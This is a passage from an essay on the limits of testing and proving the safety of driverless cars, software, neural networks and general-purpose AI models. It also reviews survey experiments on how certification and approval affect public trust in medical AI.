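If nobody had died in crashes over those miles, the formula would put the death rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The rate for human drivers is 1.09. Even a record with no deaths would narrowly fail to show that the cars were no more deadly than the average driver, and would fall far short of showing that they were safer.

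One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of failing the test by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

The national death rate is also a poor standard for a city taxi because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo advises against using national averages for this reason. A fairer local figure would change the distances somewhat, but deaths would still be rare.

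Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock estimate that if a car's death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. That is about 18 times Waymo's total mileage to June 2026.

Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 209 reported injuries over Waymo's distance. The margin of error on a rate, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of events, so Waymo's roughly 180 injury-causing crashes give a margin of about 15% either way. Chance can't explain an 82% reduction with a margin that small, so any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. The insurers' institute IIHS found a similar reduction in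 injuries with only about 50 million miles of driving, a distance that average human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering without killing anyone.

A company can therefore find out before a wide release whether its cars injure people more often than human drivers do, but not whether they kill people more often. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that regulators should write rules they can revise as evidence comes in.

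### Why fixing faults gives diminishing returns

When engineers fix the faults they find in testing, a system's reliability can grow much more slowly than the time spent testing it. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and they estimated that it would run for another 289 on average before failing again. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate had risen to 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold after nearly 12 times as much testing.

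Some faults cause errors much more often than others. Engineers usually find and remove the frequent ones first. The faults that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fault like that hardly matters on one computer, but if 100,000 phones ran the software continuously, one of them would hit it about every 18 days.

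A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Daniels and Tudor are stricter in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), where they argue that any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free operation, unless somebody can justify keeping the old data.

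### When the test differs from real use

The formula assumes that conditions in the test resemble conditions in use. Daniels and Tudor, who work in software safety, think this assumption is so often wrong that many of the statistics deserve no confidence. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for about 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020. The formula would then put the failure rate below one failure per 11,700 hours, at 95% confidence, even though the program would fail the next day.

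They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Some faults build up slowly, such as a counter overflowing after 65,535 steps, and may never appear in a one-hour run. Tests on a fleet of cars that engineers restart every night could miss such faults too.

Statisticians answer that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur, but nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will arise. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. On their account, the arithmetic in the leap-year example is correct, but the test sampled dates badly.

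This seems right, but accepting it means accepting much of Daniels and Tudor's argument. Testers can be sure they have sampled conditions fairly only if they know which conditions matter, and for complex software they often don't. It is safest to treat the formula's result as the minimum amount of testing, since a badly chosen sample could make even a much longer test worthless.

### Adding other kinds of evidence

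Developers usually have evidence beyond test results. For example, they may have used a method that worked on earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record justifies. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody had a view of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

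A test adds little to that. Suppose a failed project would produce software that breaks down once in 10,000 hours, while a successful one would produce software that almost never breaks down. The developers run the new system for 1,000 hours without a breakdown. Software from a failed project would pass this test 90% of the time, so the chance that this project failed drops only from 8.3% to 7.6%.

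Having separate teams build two versions of a program also helps, but less than one would hope. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it.

Later work by Bishop and colleagues shows how doubt limits the reliability an engineer can claim. If an engineer has doubt *x* that the failure probability is below *y*, then in the worst case the chance of failure on the next demand is *x* + *y* − *xy*. For an engineer who is 99% confident that a protection system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, this is about 1 in 100, because the system might fail on every demand if the engineer is wrong. Even a claim of one in 1,000 may therefore not be cautious enough. To make that claim from a belief that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the engineer would need to be 99.91% confident. The worst case is very pessimistic,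 and a long run without failures improves it.

In the early 1990s, the main protection software for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted this weaker requirement, and later tests under realistic conditions supported the claim that the software met it. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without a failure would justify the one-in-1,000 claim at 99% confidence. The example is reassuring because the engineers reduced their claim to one they could check.

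Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more demands, but that doubts about the simulator, and about its ability to recognise a failure, then became more important. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

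### What a proof covers

Testing checks a sample of the possible inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them within a stated range. For example, the image classifier in an app that assesses rashes receives a photograph as a list of numbers, calculates a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. The classifier is robust around a photograph *x* if the label stays the same whenever each number changes by no more than a small amount ε. In symbols, if |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*, then label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

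Nobody could test a system on every slightly altered version of a photograph. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions has more than 70,000 digits.

A proof avoids this by working with ranges. Suppose a photograph has only two pixels, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, and ε is 0.15. The network computes *a* − *b* as the score for "dangerous" and *a* + *b* − 1 as the score for "harmless", and replaces negative scores with zero. The original photograph scores 0.5 for "dangerous" and 0.1 for "harmless".

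When the pixels vary, *a* can be anything from 0.65 to 0.95, and *b* anything from 0.15 to 0.45. The score for "dangerous" then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the score for "harmless" between 0 and 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the calculation doesn't show whether "dangerous" always scores higher.

Splitting the proof into two cases shows that the classifier is robust around this photograph, because "dangerous" scores higher than "harmless" in both. If *a* + *b* is at most 1, "harmless" scores zero and "dangerous" scores at least 0.2. If *a* + *b* is more than 1, "dangerous" scores higher by 1 − 2*b*, which is at least 0.1.

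This example needed only one split. In a real network, each unit that might or might not be cut off at zero can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce more than a million billion cases. Verification programs avoid most of this work by calculating tighter ranges. In 2022, the annual verification competition VNN-COMP included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The largest language models have thousands of times as many. Size is only part of the difficulty, because a proof is much easier when ε is tiny or only a few pixels can change.

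Even a successful proof covers just one photograph and one kind of change. It doesn't cover a shadow across the arm, a different camera or the next patient. It also doesn't show that the original label was correct, because a classifier that labelled every photograph "harmless" would be perfectly robust.

### Why a proof needs a specification

People care whether the app flags dangerous rashes. To prove that it does, somebody would first have to define, in terms of pixel values, which photographs show a dangerous rash. Nobody knows how to write that definition. If the developers did, they could have programmed it directly instead of training a network on examples.

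Some networks have simple jobs. If a network controls a heater, its designers can require that it never turn the heat on above 80 degrees, and then try to prove that it never does. This proof would be useful, though it would still depend on the thermometer working.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs. They were more worried that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the real world. For example, the Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw had software that met its specification. In 2011 they added that proof tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

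### Why general-purpose models are harder to verify

The same language model may repair a spreadsheet and give an opinion on a rash. It has no complete specification against which to prove its behavior correct, and nobody can draw a representative sample of its future tasks, because people keep finding new uses for it.

An agent's overall success rate depends heavily on its mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A team whose work was 80% monitoring and 20% writing model-serving code would see a success rate of about 68%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be about 36%. Both figures would be accurate, but a third team could not use either to predict its own success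 rate.

Checking the test answers is also a problem. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a seriously harmful answer less than once in a million times. The developer needs 3 million answers without a failure, which a popular model could produce quickly. But if a person took five minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work.

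Another model could mark the answers. If it missed one harmful answer in five at random, the developer would need only 25% more answers to compensate, but if it always missed a certain kind of harmful answer, no number of answers would be enough. Littlewood and Strigini described this difficulty in 2011. It is much worse here because people can disagree about whether advice was harmful, whereas a reactor either shuts down or doesn't.

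METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has made the best-known attempt to measure general-purpose models. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and reports each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

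Rapid progress makes measurement harder because longer tasks take more resources to set, and finding out how long people need for them takes many hours of skilled work. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how uncertainty in those human times affects the results. The doubling rate changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that also holds for the newest results, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

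METR has added tasks that require judgment, on which models do worse. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, these results are a reason not to leave the testing of AI to AI where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

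Tests may also make systems look better at ordinary work than they are. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists ways METR's original tasks were easier than real ones, all of which METR had acknowledged. Every task could be scored automatically, none involved working with other agents, and few penalised mistakes. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A horizon of 27 hours would suggest much higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

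Part of this gap may come from how the two organisations count hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its times are for someone new to a project, like a freelance contractor. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, a task it rates at three hours might take a contractor several days. The models and tasks also differ. Still, a prediction of an agent's performance at OpenAI based on the test result alone would probably have been too optimistic.

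Neither figure was meant to show that a model is safe to rely on. A system that succeeds half the time is impressive when the task takes a skilled person three days, but the claims in the first table allow only one failure in thousands or millions. Developers also update their models often, and under Daniels and Tudor's rule each update restarts the count.

### Whether AI makes proof cheaper

AI has made one kind of verification, the checking of proofs by computer, much easier. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They produced a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten this version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

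We can accept Claude's proof without verifying Claude, because a checker confirms the proof. The same approach works for software. A model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a checker much simpler than the model can reject the proof if it is wrong.

AI should make verified software considerably cheaper where proof is the main expense. At Darlington, people compared tables with code by hand, and even in the 1990s redesign they had to handle the roughly 30% of blocks that the automated prover could not verify. AI could plausibly do most of that work now. It could also repeat the proof after every update, which would answer Daniels and Tudor's complaint about restarting the count, at least for the properties that the proof covers.

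If proofs account for 60% of the cost of verifying a product, making them free still leaves the other 40%, which goes on work that a proof checker can't do. Part of that work is checking that the specification is right. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agreed on what it says long before anyone proved it, and a reader can check that the Lean version states it correctly without reading the other 76,000 lines. The specification for a hospital's software may be thousands of lines long, and doctors may disagree about what it should require. AI can draft it, but somebody who understands the hospital still has to decide whether it is right.

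Cheap proofs also do little for the rash app or for a language model's advice, because nobody can write the specification.

### What people can reasonably demand

People can reasonably demand extensive verification of small systems with a fixed job, such as a reactor's shutdown software. The developer can write down what the software must do, prove that the code does it, and test it on tens of thousands of realistic demands. The British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need greater reliability must have a separate backup, which is a sensible rule elsewhere too.

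It makes less sense to demand proof that an aircraft's software fails less than once in a billion hours, because testing can't provide it. A regulator who insists on such proof will get paperwork that doesn't establish the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have designers make aircraft that don't depend on such a claim, for example by keeping critical functions simple and separate. Where that isn't possible, regulators should say openly that they are accepting the software on weaker grounds.

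Systems that interpret images or traffic have no full specification, so they should mainly be tested on a fair sample of real cases. To show that the rash app misses no more than one dangerous rash in 1,000, its maker must test it on about 3,000 dangerous rashes without a miss. Showing this separately for each of six ranges of skin tone would take about 18,000, which is expensive but possible. If only 200 photographs of a disease exist, even a perfect result would show only that the app misses fewer than about 1 in 67 cases, and the maker should say so.

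A small release of driverless cars can provide evidence that testing can't. A hundred cars driving around the clock would cover about 22 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have about 17 reported injuries over that distance at the national rate. If the driverless cars were much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers, that would probably be clear within the year. A regulator could make expansion depend on the result, and keep counting deaths until there were enough data to judge those too.

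Nobody can verify a general-purpose model for everything people might ask of it, so demanding evidence for each serious use is more useful. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records should test the version it will run, on its own records, and test it again after each update. It is better still to use the model where something else can check the result, as the proof checker Lean does with a formal proof. If nobody can check an answer in time and a mistake could kill someone, a high score on a general benchmark is not enough evidence to let the model decide alone.

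## Whether proof of testing makes people more willing to accept a system

Good evidence about a system is expensive, and its maker has more reason to pay for it if patients or customers care about it. Many say they do. In *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) asked 982 US adults about an AI tool that helps doctors check for eye damage from diabetes. Two-thirds said it was important to them that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it.

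People can agree that approval is important without giving anything up, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would choose an approved tool over a more accurate unapproved one, or whether approval would persuade them to do without a doctor in the room. Researchers use conjoint experiments to find out.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, participants see two options side by side, each with several features, and choose the one they prefer. A computer sets every feature at random. One option might have official approval but mediocre accuracy, while the other is more accurate but has no approval. Participants repeat this with several new pairs.

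Suppose participants see 1,000 approved options and 1,000 unapproved ones, and choose 560 of the approved and 440 of the unapproved. The computer assigned approval at random, so the approved options were, on average, no more accurate or convenient than the others. The gap of 12 percentage points is therefore the effect of approval on people's choices, averaged over the other features that varied. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect.

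### Choosing a visit for a rash

The largest such experiment on medical AI uses almost the same case as the rash app. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and going to a medical facility where a booth photographs it and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Each participant compared six pairs of visits, for 36,000 visits in all, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Every visit involved AI, and all cost the same.

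| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.325 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.248 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +0.184 |
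| AI trained on data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +0.119 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +0.078 |

The margins of error are small, at most about 0.015 either way, and the trust ratings followed nearly the same pattern. So approval and certification make people more willing to accept a medical AI system, at least in a survey.

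The Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, represented the national laboratories that some people propose for assessing medical AI. Its certificate increased people's willingness to accept a system as much as FDA approval did. A certificate from the local hospital had a smaller effect, although of the three, only a local check can show that the system works with that hospital's patients and staff.

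Some visits came with a warning that the AI had learned from data that was disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people. Participants were no less likely to choose these visits than visits with no information about the data. Perhaps they assumed the data was unrepresentative when they were told nothing about it, or perhaps the warning didn't bother them. Either way, a maker would gain by using representative data and saying so.

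### What the averages say

An effect of 0.184 for a clinician means that people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. These percentages understate the preference, because in half of the pairs both visits had a clinician or neither did, so having a clinician couldn't affect the choice. When only one visit had a clinician, about 68% of people must have chosen it. The same calculation gives about 61% for FDA approval.

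Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. This is true over the range they tested, but that range starts with an AI system worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. More than half of the 0.325 comes from reaching a general practitioner's level. Improving from there to a specialist's level adds 0.057, less than a certificate from the local hospital does, and improving to better than a specialist adds 0.134, less than having a clinician present does. A company whose system already matches a general practitioner might therefore attract more patients by getting the system approved than by making it as good as a specialist.

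The averages also don't show how features combine. Approval might add 11 points to every kind of visit, or it might add 22 points when no clinician is present and nothing when one is, which would give the same average. In the second case, approval would have twice the average effect in places that are short of doctors but wouldn't help a clinic that already has one in the room. The three effects of approval and certification also can't be added together to predict that a visit with all three gains 30 points. Bracic and colleagues say their design can't evaluate such combinations.

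An average over people can mislead in a similar way. The 61% who chose the approved visit could reflect 22% of people who always insist on approval, with everyone else ignoring it and splitting evenly. Or everyone might lean slightly towards approval. In the first case, a hospital that uses an unapproved system would permanently lose the patients who insist on approval. In the second, it might win over most patients with better performance.

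### People notice approval more than thorough testing

Bracic and colleagues didn't vary how thoroughly the AI had been tested. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, came closer. They wrote labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. In one experiment, 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

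| What the label said | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has approved the device, rather than no mention | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy, rather than low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| A health care provider checks the results, rather than no mention | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefits over usual care, rather than no mention | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, rather than out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
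| Medical experts endorse the device, rather than no mention | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External validation, rather than internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive auditing, rather than reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Information about proactive auditing had an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Information about external validation, which means testing a model on patients other than those whose data were used to develop it, had a small but detectable effect. In a second experiment, where patients rated labels one at a time, neither kind of information had a detectable effect on trust or willingness to use the device.

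These patients gave a lot of weight to the accuracy figure but hardly any to whether outsiders had confirmed it. This matters because the figure may not hold for patients unlike those the developers studied, and external validation is a way to check.

The comparison is a limited test of validation, though, because every label, whether or not it mentioned regulatory approval, said that somebody had tested the device and had a plan for dealing with faults. The experiment shows that patients care little which kind of testing a device has had, but it doesn't show that they would accept an untested one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people that the basics were in place. The instructions also said that the patient's own provider had recommended the device, which probably added to the reassurance.

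If patients generally respond this way, makers have a strong incentive to obtain approval and advertise a high accuracy figure, but little commercial reason to pay for a more demanding test. A regulator can correct this by requiring external validation for approval. Patients who look only for approval would then benefit from the validation without having to understand it. If approval doesn't require good validation, patients are unlikely to ask for it themselves.

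Approval also made people want fewer checks. In the second experiment, the odds of agreeing more strongly with "I would seek a second opinion" were 37% lower when the label mentioned approval. That is reasonable if the regulator tested the device on people like the patient, but a careless approval is more harmful when it also discourages people from checking for mistakes.

The information raised trust more among patients who were good at reading health information. Approval raised their trust by 25 points, compared with 14 for other patients, and accuracy raised it by 22 points, compared with 11. Almost four in five participants had a university degree, so the effects would probably be smaller in the general population.

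### Who does the vouching

People may care more about who tested a system than how it was tested. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) ran two conjoint experiments with 203 Germans and found that the certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than anything else about a certificate. The certification criteria and how often the certification was repeated mattered moderately. Codes of conduct and certificates that companies gave themselves had negligible effects.

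Participants also wanted different things certified depending on the risk. For high-risk uses, they found a certificate for the AI application itself more convincing than one for the maker's development process or management system. This matches Jackson's call for direct evidence about the product. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system seemed to work best.

In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants rewarded firms for carrying out AI audits, but valued self-audits less than external ones. Self-audits may therefore have some value to a company, but one that wants public approval has some reason to hire an outside auditor even where the law doesn't require it.

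*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, reports survey experiments on election audits with 2,000 Americans. How officials conducted an audit and who was in charge affected voters' confidence much more than what the audit found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. Voters may reasonably see a small, honestly reported error as a sign that the audit works. But if people judge AI audits in the same way, a company could publish a mediocre result from a respected auditor and lose little by it, which would be good for openness but less good for the product's users.

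Approval is also less persuasive to people who distrust whoever gives it. In the eye-screening survey, Republicans, Black people and Hispanic people were less likely to call FDA approval important. The odds for Republicans were 0.43 times those for otherwise similar Democrats, so if 75% of Democrats called it important, about 56% of Republicans would. An approval mark may therefore be least persuasive to some of the groups that already have reasons to be wary of medical institutions.

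Carmona Clavijo and colleagues had expected people who were comfortable with the tool to care less about approval, but these people cared more. Perhaps they were comfortable partly because they assumed the FDA would check it. The result could also arise because some people tend to agree with survey statements in general. Participants rated statements about comfort and about approval on the same scale, from "not at all true" to "very true", so people with this tendency would score high on both.

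### Permits, investments and hospital care

Evidence of good performance also matters outside medicine. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019, before the recent boom in AI. Participants chose between systems for deciding applications for work visas and parking permits. The systems got 80%, 90% or 99% of decisions right, and officials' share of the decision ranged from none to 75%. They also differed in cost, in whether applicants could appeal and in whether information about the algorithm was available.

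Accuracy and cost had much larger effects than the official's share of the decision. In the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath says that "citizens want working technology" and will forgo heavy human supervision to get it. People still preferred more human involvement for visas, and for parking permits where the rules left officials little discretion. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the officials' share of the decision to 25%. They may have worried about favouritism, which an algorithm could reduce.

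Here too, the results depend on the ranges the researchers chose. Going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts wrong decisions from 20 in 100 to 1, and visa costs ranged from £10 to £1,000. Almost any other factor would look minor beside differences that large. If the researchers had compared systems that were 97% and 99% accurate, the official might have mattered more than the extra accuracy.

Horvath and colleagues examined combinations, which the rash experiment could not. They expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of systems that were inaccurate, expensive or opaque, but found little evidence that it did. The main exception was that people accepted costly parking permits more readily when officials made most of the decision. So adding an official to a system that gets 20% of decisions wrong would probably not make people much more willing to accept it.

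In a Hungarian experiment, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, examined how people judge a system when they don't know how well it performs. They described decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment to 2,100 people. Some participants read about decisions with human involvement, and others about decisions supported by an automated system. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more in every field except investment. Those who understood AI well or worried little about privacy minded the automated system less.

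This fits the British result better than it might seem to. Without test results, one of the few clues to whether a decision will be sound is whether a person is involved. The Hungarian participants may have wanted a human largely because they expected a human to make better decisions. If so, good evidence about the system's accuracy would have narrowed the gap. Investment may be an exception because people already think of it as a matter of calculation.

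In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,030 German adults about AI in hospitals and found that they, too, cared most about reliability. The sample is better than most because the researchers drew it at random from the general population instead of relying on volunteers. Reliability explained up to 10.5% of the variation in people's answers, transparency up to 4%, cost up to 1.5% and the system's independence from doctors up to 1.3%. Participants wanted AI to be more reliable than current care.

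Even the highest percentages for each feature add up to only about 17% of the variation. The rest comes from differences between people and from things the researchers didn't vary. A person who strongly dislikes the idea of AI in hospitals is unlikely to change her mind because of a better test report.

People don't always put accuracy first, either. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish conjoint experiment by Ploug and colleagues, in which about 1,000 adults chose between hospitals that used AI. The most important feature was whether doctors remained responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether anyone could explain the system's decisions, and then whether someone had tested it for discrimination. Accuracy was also one of the features, but it was not in the top three. The Danes may have valued responsibility more, or the experiment may have offered them a narrower range of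 accuracy.

A better way to compare features is to ask how much accuracy people would give up for each one. Gibbons (2025), in *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, registered such an experiment, with a planned sample of 2,211 British adults, about software that helps social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In its scenario, social workers without the software miss 10 children at risk in every 100 they assess, and investigate another 10 who are safe. Each imaginary program reduces either kind of mistake by between 0 and 10. The answers should show, for example, how many more missed children people would accept in return for a program whose workings are public. That is more useful to a council than learning that people like both accuracy and openness. Gibbons had posted no results when the registration was last updated, in July 2025.

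### Why real decisions may differ

The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. A person with an actual rash may be in pain, in a hurry or unable to get another appointment, and will rarely see two visits compared in a table. Certification also can't reassure patients who don't know about it, and Bracic and colleagues point out that patients seldom receive information about how well an AI system performs or who approved it. Some don't know that their care involves AI at all.

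Information may also change opinions more than behaviour, as it did in Bauhs and Cooke's 1994 study of an expert system. That was a single experiment on a very different kind of program, but it observed how people used the system's advice. An 11-point increase in hypothetical choices could easily shrink to a few points in a clinic.

Zhu and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to put false labels on a real device, since patients would make medical decisions based on invented figures. They are right, but researchers could still run an experiment on a real device with true labels, which would give much better evidence than another survey. A hospital that uses an approved system could tell a random half of its patients about the approval and the test results, give the other half the usual information, and count how many in each group agree to an AI reading and how many ask for a second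 opinion.

A deeper problem is that participants had no reason to doubt the performance claims. When Bracic and colleagues told participants that an AI system was "better than a specialist", participants could take this as a fact about the imaginary visit. A real patient would usually hear it from the company that sells the system or from a clinic that has paid for it, and might well wonder whether it was true.

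Approval and certification are partly ways to make claims about performance believable, so the experiments probably understate their value. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance that a system is better than a specialist, as its maker says, and an even chance that it is worse than a general practitioner. On a simple average, the maker's claim would make her about 16 points more likely to choose the visit, half the 32.5 points it would add if she fully believed it. A regulator who convinced her that the claim was true could add the other 16, which is more than the 11 points that approval added in the experiment. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that their design separates performance from approval, while the two are linked in real care. Their results therefore don't show that patients want performance but have little need for anyone to verify it.

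### Labels that nobody has earned

The experiments that most clearly show that labels increase trust also show why labels can be dangerous. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a "trustworthy AI" label, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Only some saw a certification label with a short explanation. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system in both experiments. In the second, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one.

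The third experiment is the most informative, because its participants roughly matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. People who saw the label rated their trust in the system's competence at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.27 for those who didn't. They rated their willingness to use it at 4.04, compared with 3.40. The label worked about equally well for job applications and music recommendations. Participants recognised that the job mattered more, but they don't seem to have required stronger evidence when a mistake would do them more harm.

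Some participants in this experiment rated one system with the label and another without it, while others rated two systems without it. The first group rated the unlabelled system lower for competence than the second group did (3.92 versus 4.21) and was less willing to use it. A label can therefore harm competitors that don't have one, including a small company whose product is just as good but which can't afford certification.

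All of these systems were fictional, so nobody had examined them and no label was earned. The participants' reaction was understandable, since the researchers had told them that a panel of experts had checked the labelled systems. But it depended only on the label and its explanation, so it would have been the same if the experts had been careless.

Whether that reaction is sensible depends on how good the certifier is. Suppose 100 systems are on the market, 80 safe and 20 unsafe. A careful certifier examines all of them and approves 76 of the safe ones and 6 of the unsafe ones. A careless certifier approves any system whose developer pays, and the developers of half the safe systems and half the unsafe ones pay.

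| | Careful certifier | Careless certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled systems that are unsafe | 6 of 82 (7%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Unlabelled systems that are unsafe | 14 of 18 (78%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

People are right to trust labelled systems more and unlabelled ones less if the certifier is careful. A careless certifier's label is no evidence that a system can be trusted, but it would still change which systems people use. Careful certifiers also make mistakes. The FDA, for example, had certified the machine behind the Panama overdoses.

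Public demand is unlikely to keep certifiers careful. People can see a system's label and may recognise the certifier's name, but they can't easily tell how thoroughly the certifier checked the system. A company choosing between two equally respected certifiers would also have a reason to pick the more lenient one.

Certifiers could make their work easier to judge by publishing how many systems they reject and how many certified systems later turn out to be unsafe. Most patients would probably give these figures no more attention than Zhu's participants gave external validation. But hospitals, insurers and journalists could see if a certifier had never rejected a system.

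## Whether human review makes up for missing verification

Organisations that can't show how well a system works often promise that a person will check its decisions. This assumes that a system nobody has fully verified is still safe enough to use if somebody can overrule it. Many of the legal duties of oversight described earlier rest on the same assumption, which may also be part of why patients like to have a clinician in the room. Whether the assumption is correct depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many the reviewer adds.

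### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, so there are 50 errors and 950 correct decisions. A reviewer looks at every case. She catches a share *c* of the errors, but she also overturns a share *w* of the correct decisions. The number of errors left is

50(1 − *c*) + 950*w*

Suppose an automated system gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer overrules more of the 50 wrong decisions than of the 950 right ones. The reviewer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

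| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules only when fairly sure | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Catches as many, but overrules more freely | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Distrusts the machine | 40 | 95 | 105 |

The last reviewer catches four in five of the system's errors and wrongly changes only one in ten of its correct decisions, but she still more than doubles the number of mistakes.

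The threshold depends on the machine's error rate. It is 4 for a machine that gets 20% of cases wrong and 99 for one that gets 1% wrong, so a more accurate machine is harder to improve on. An organisation that hasn't measured its machine's error rate can't work out the threshold its reviewers have to meet.

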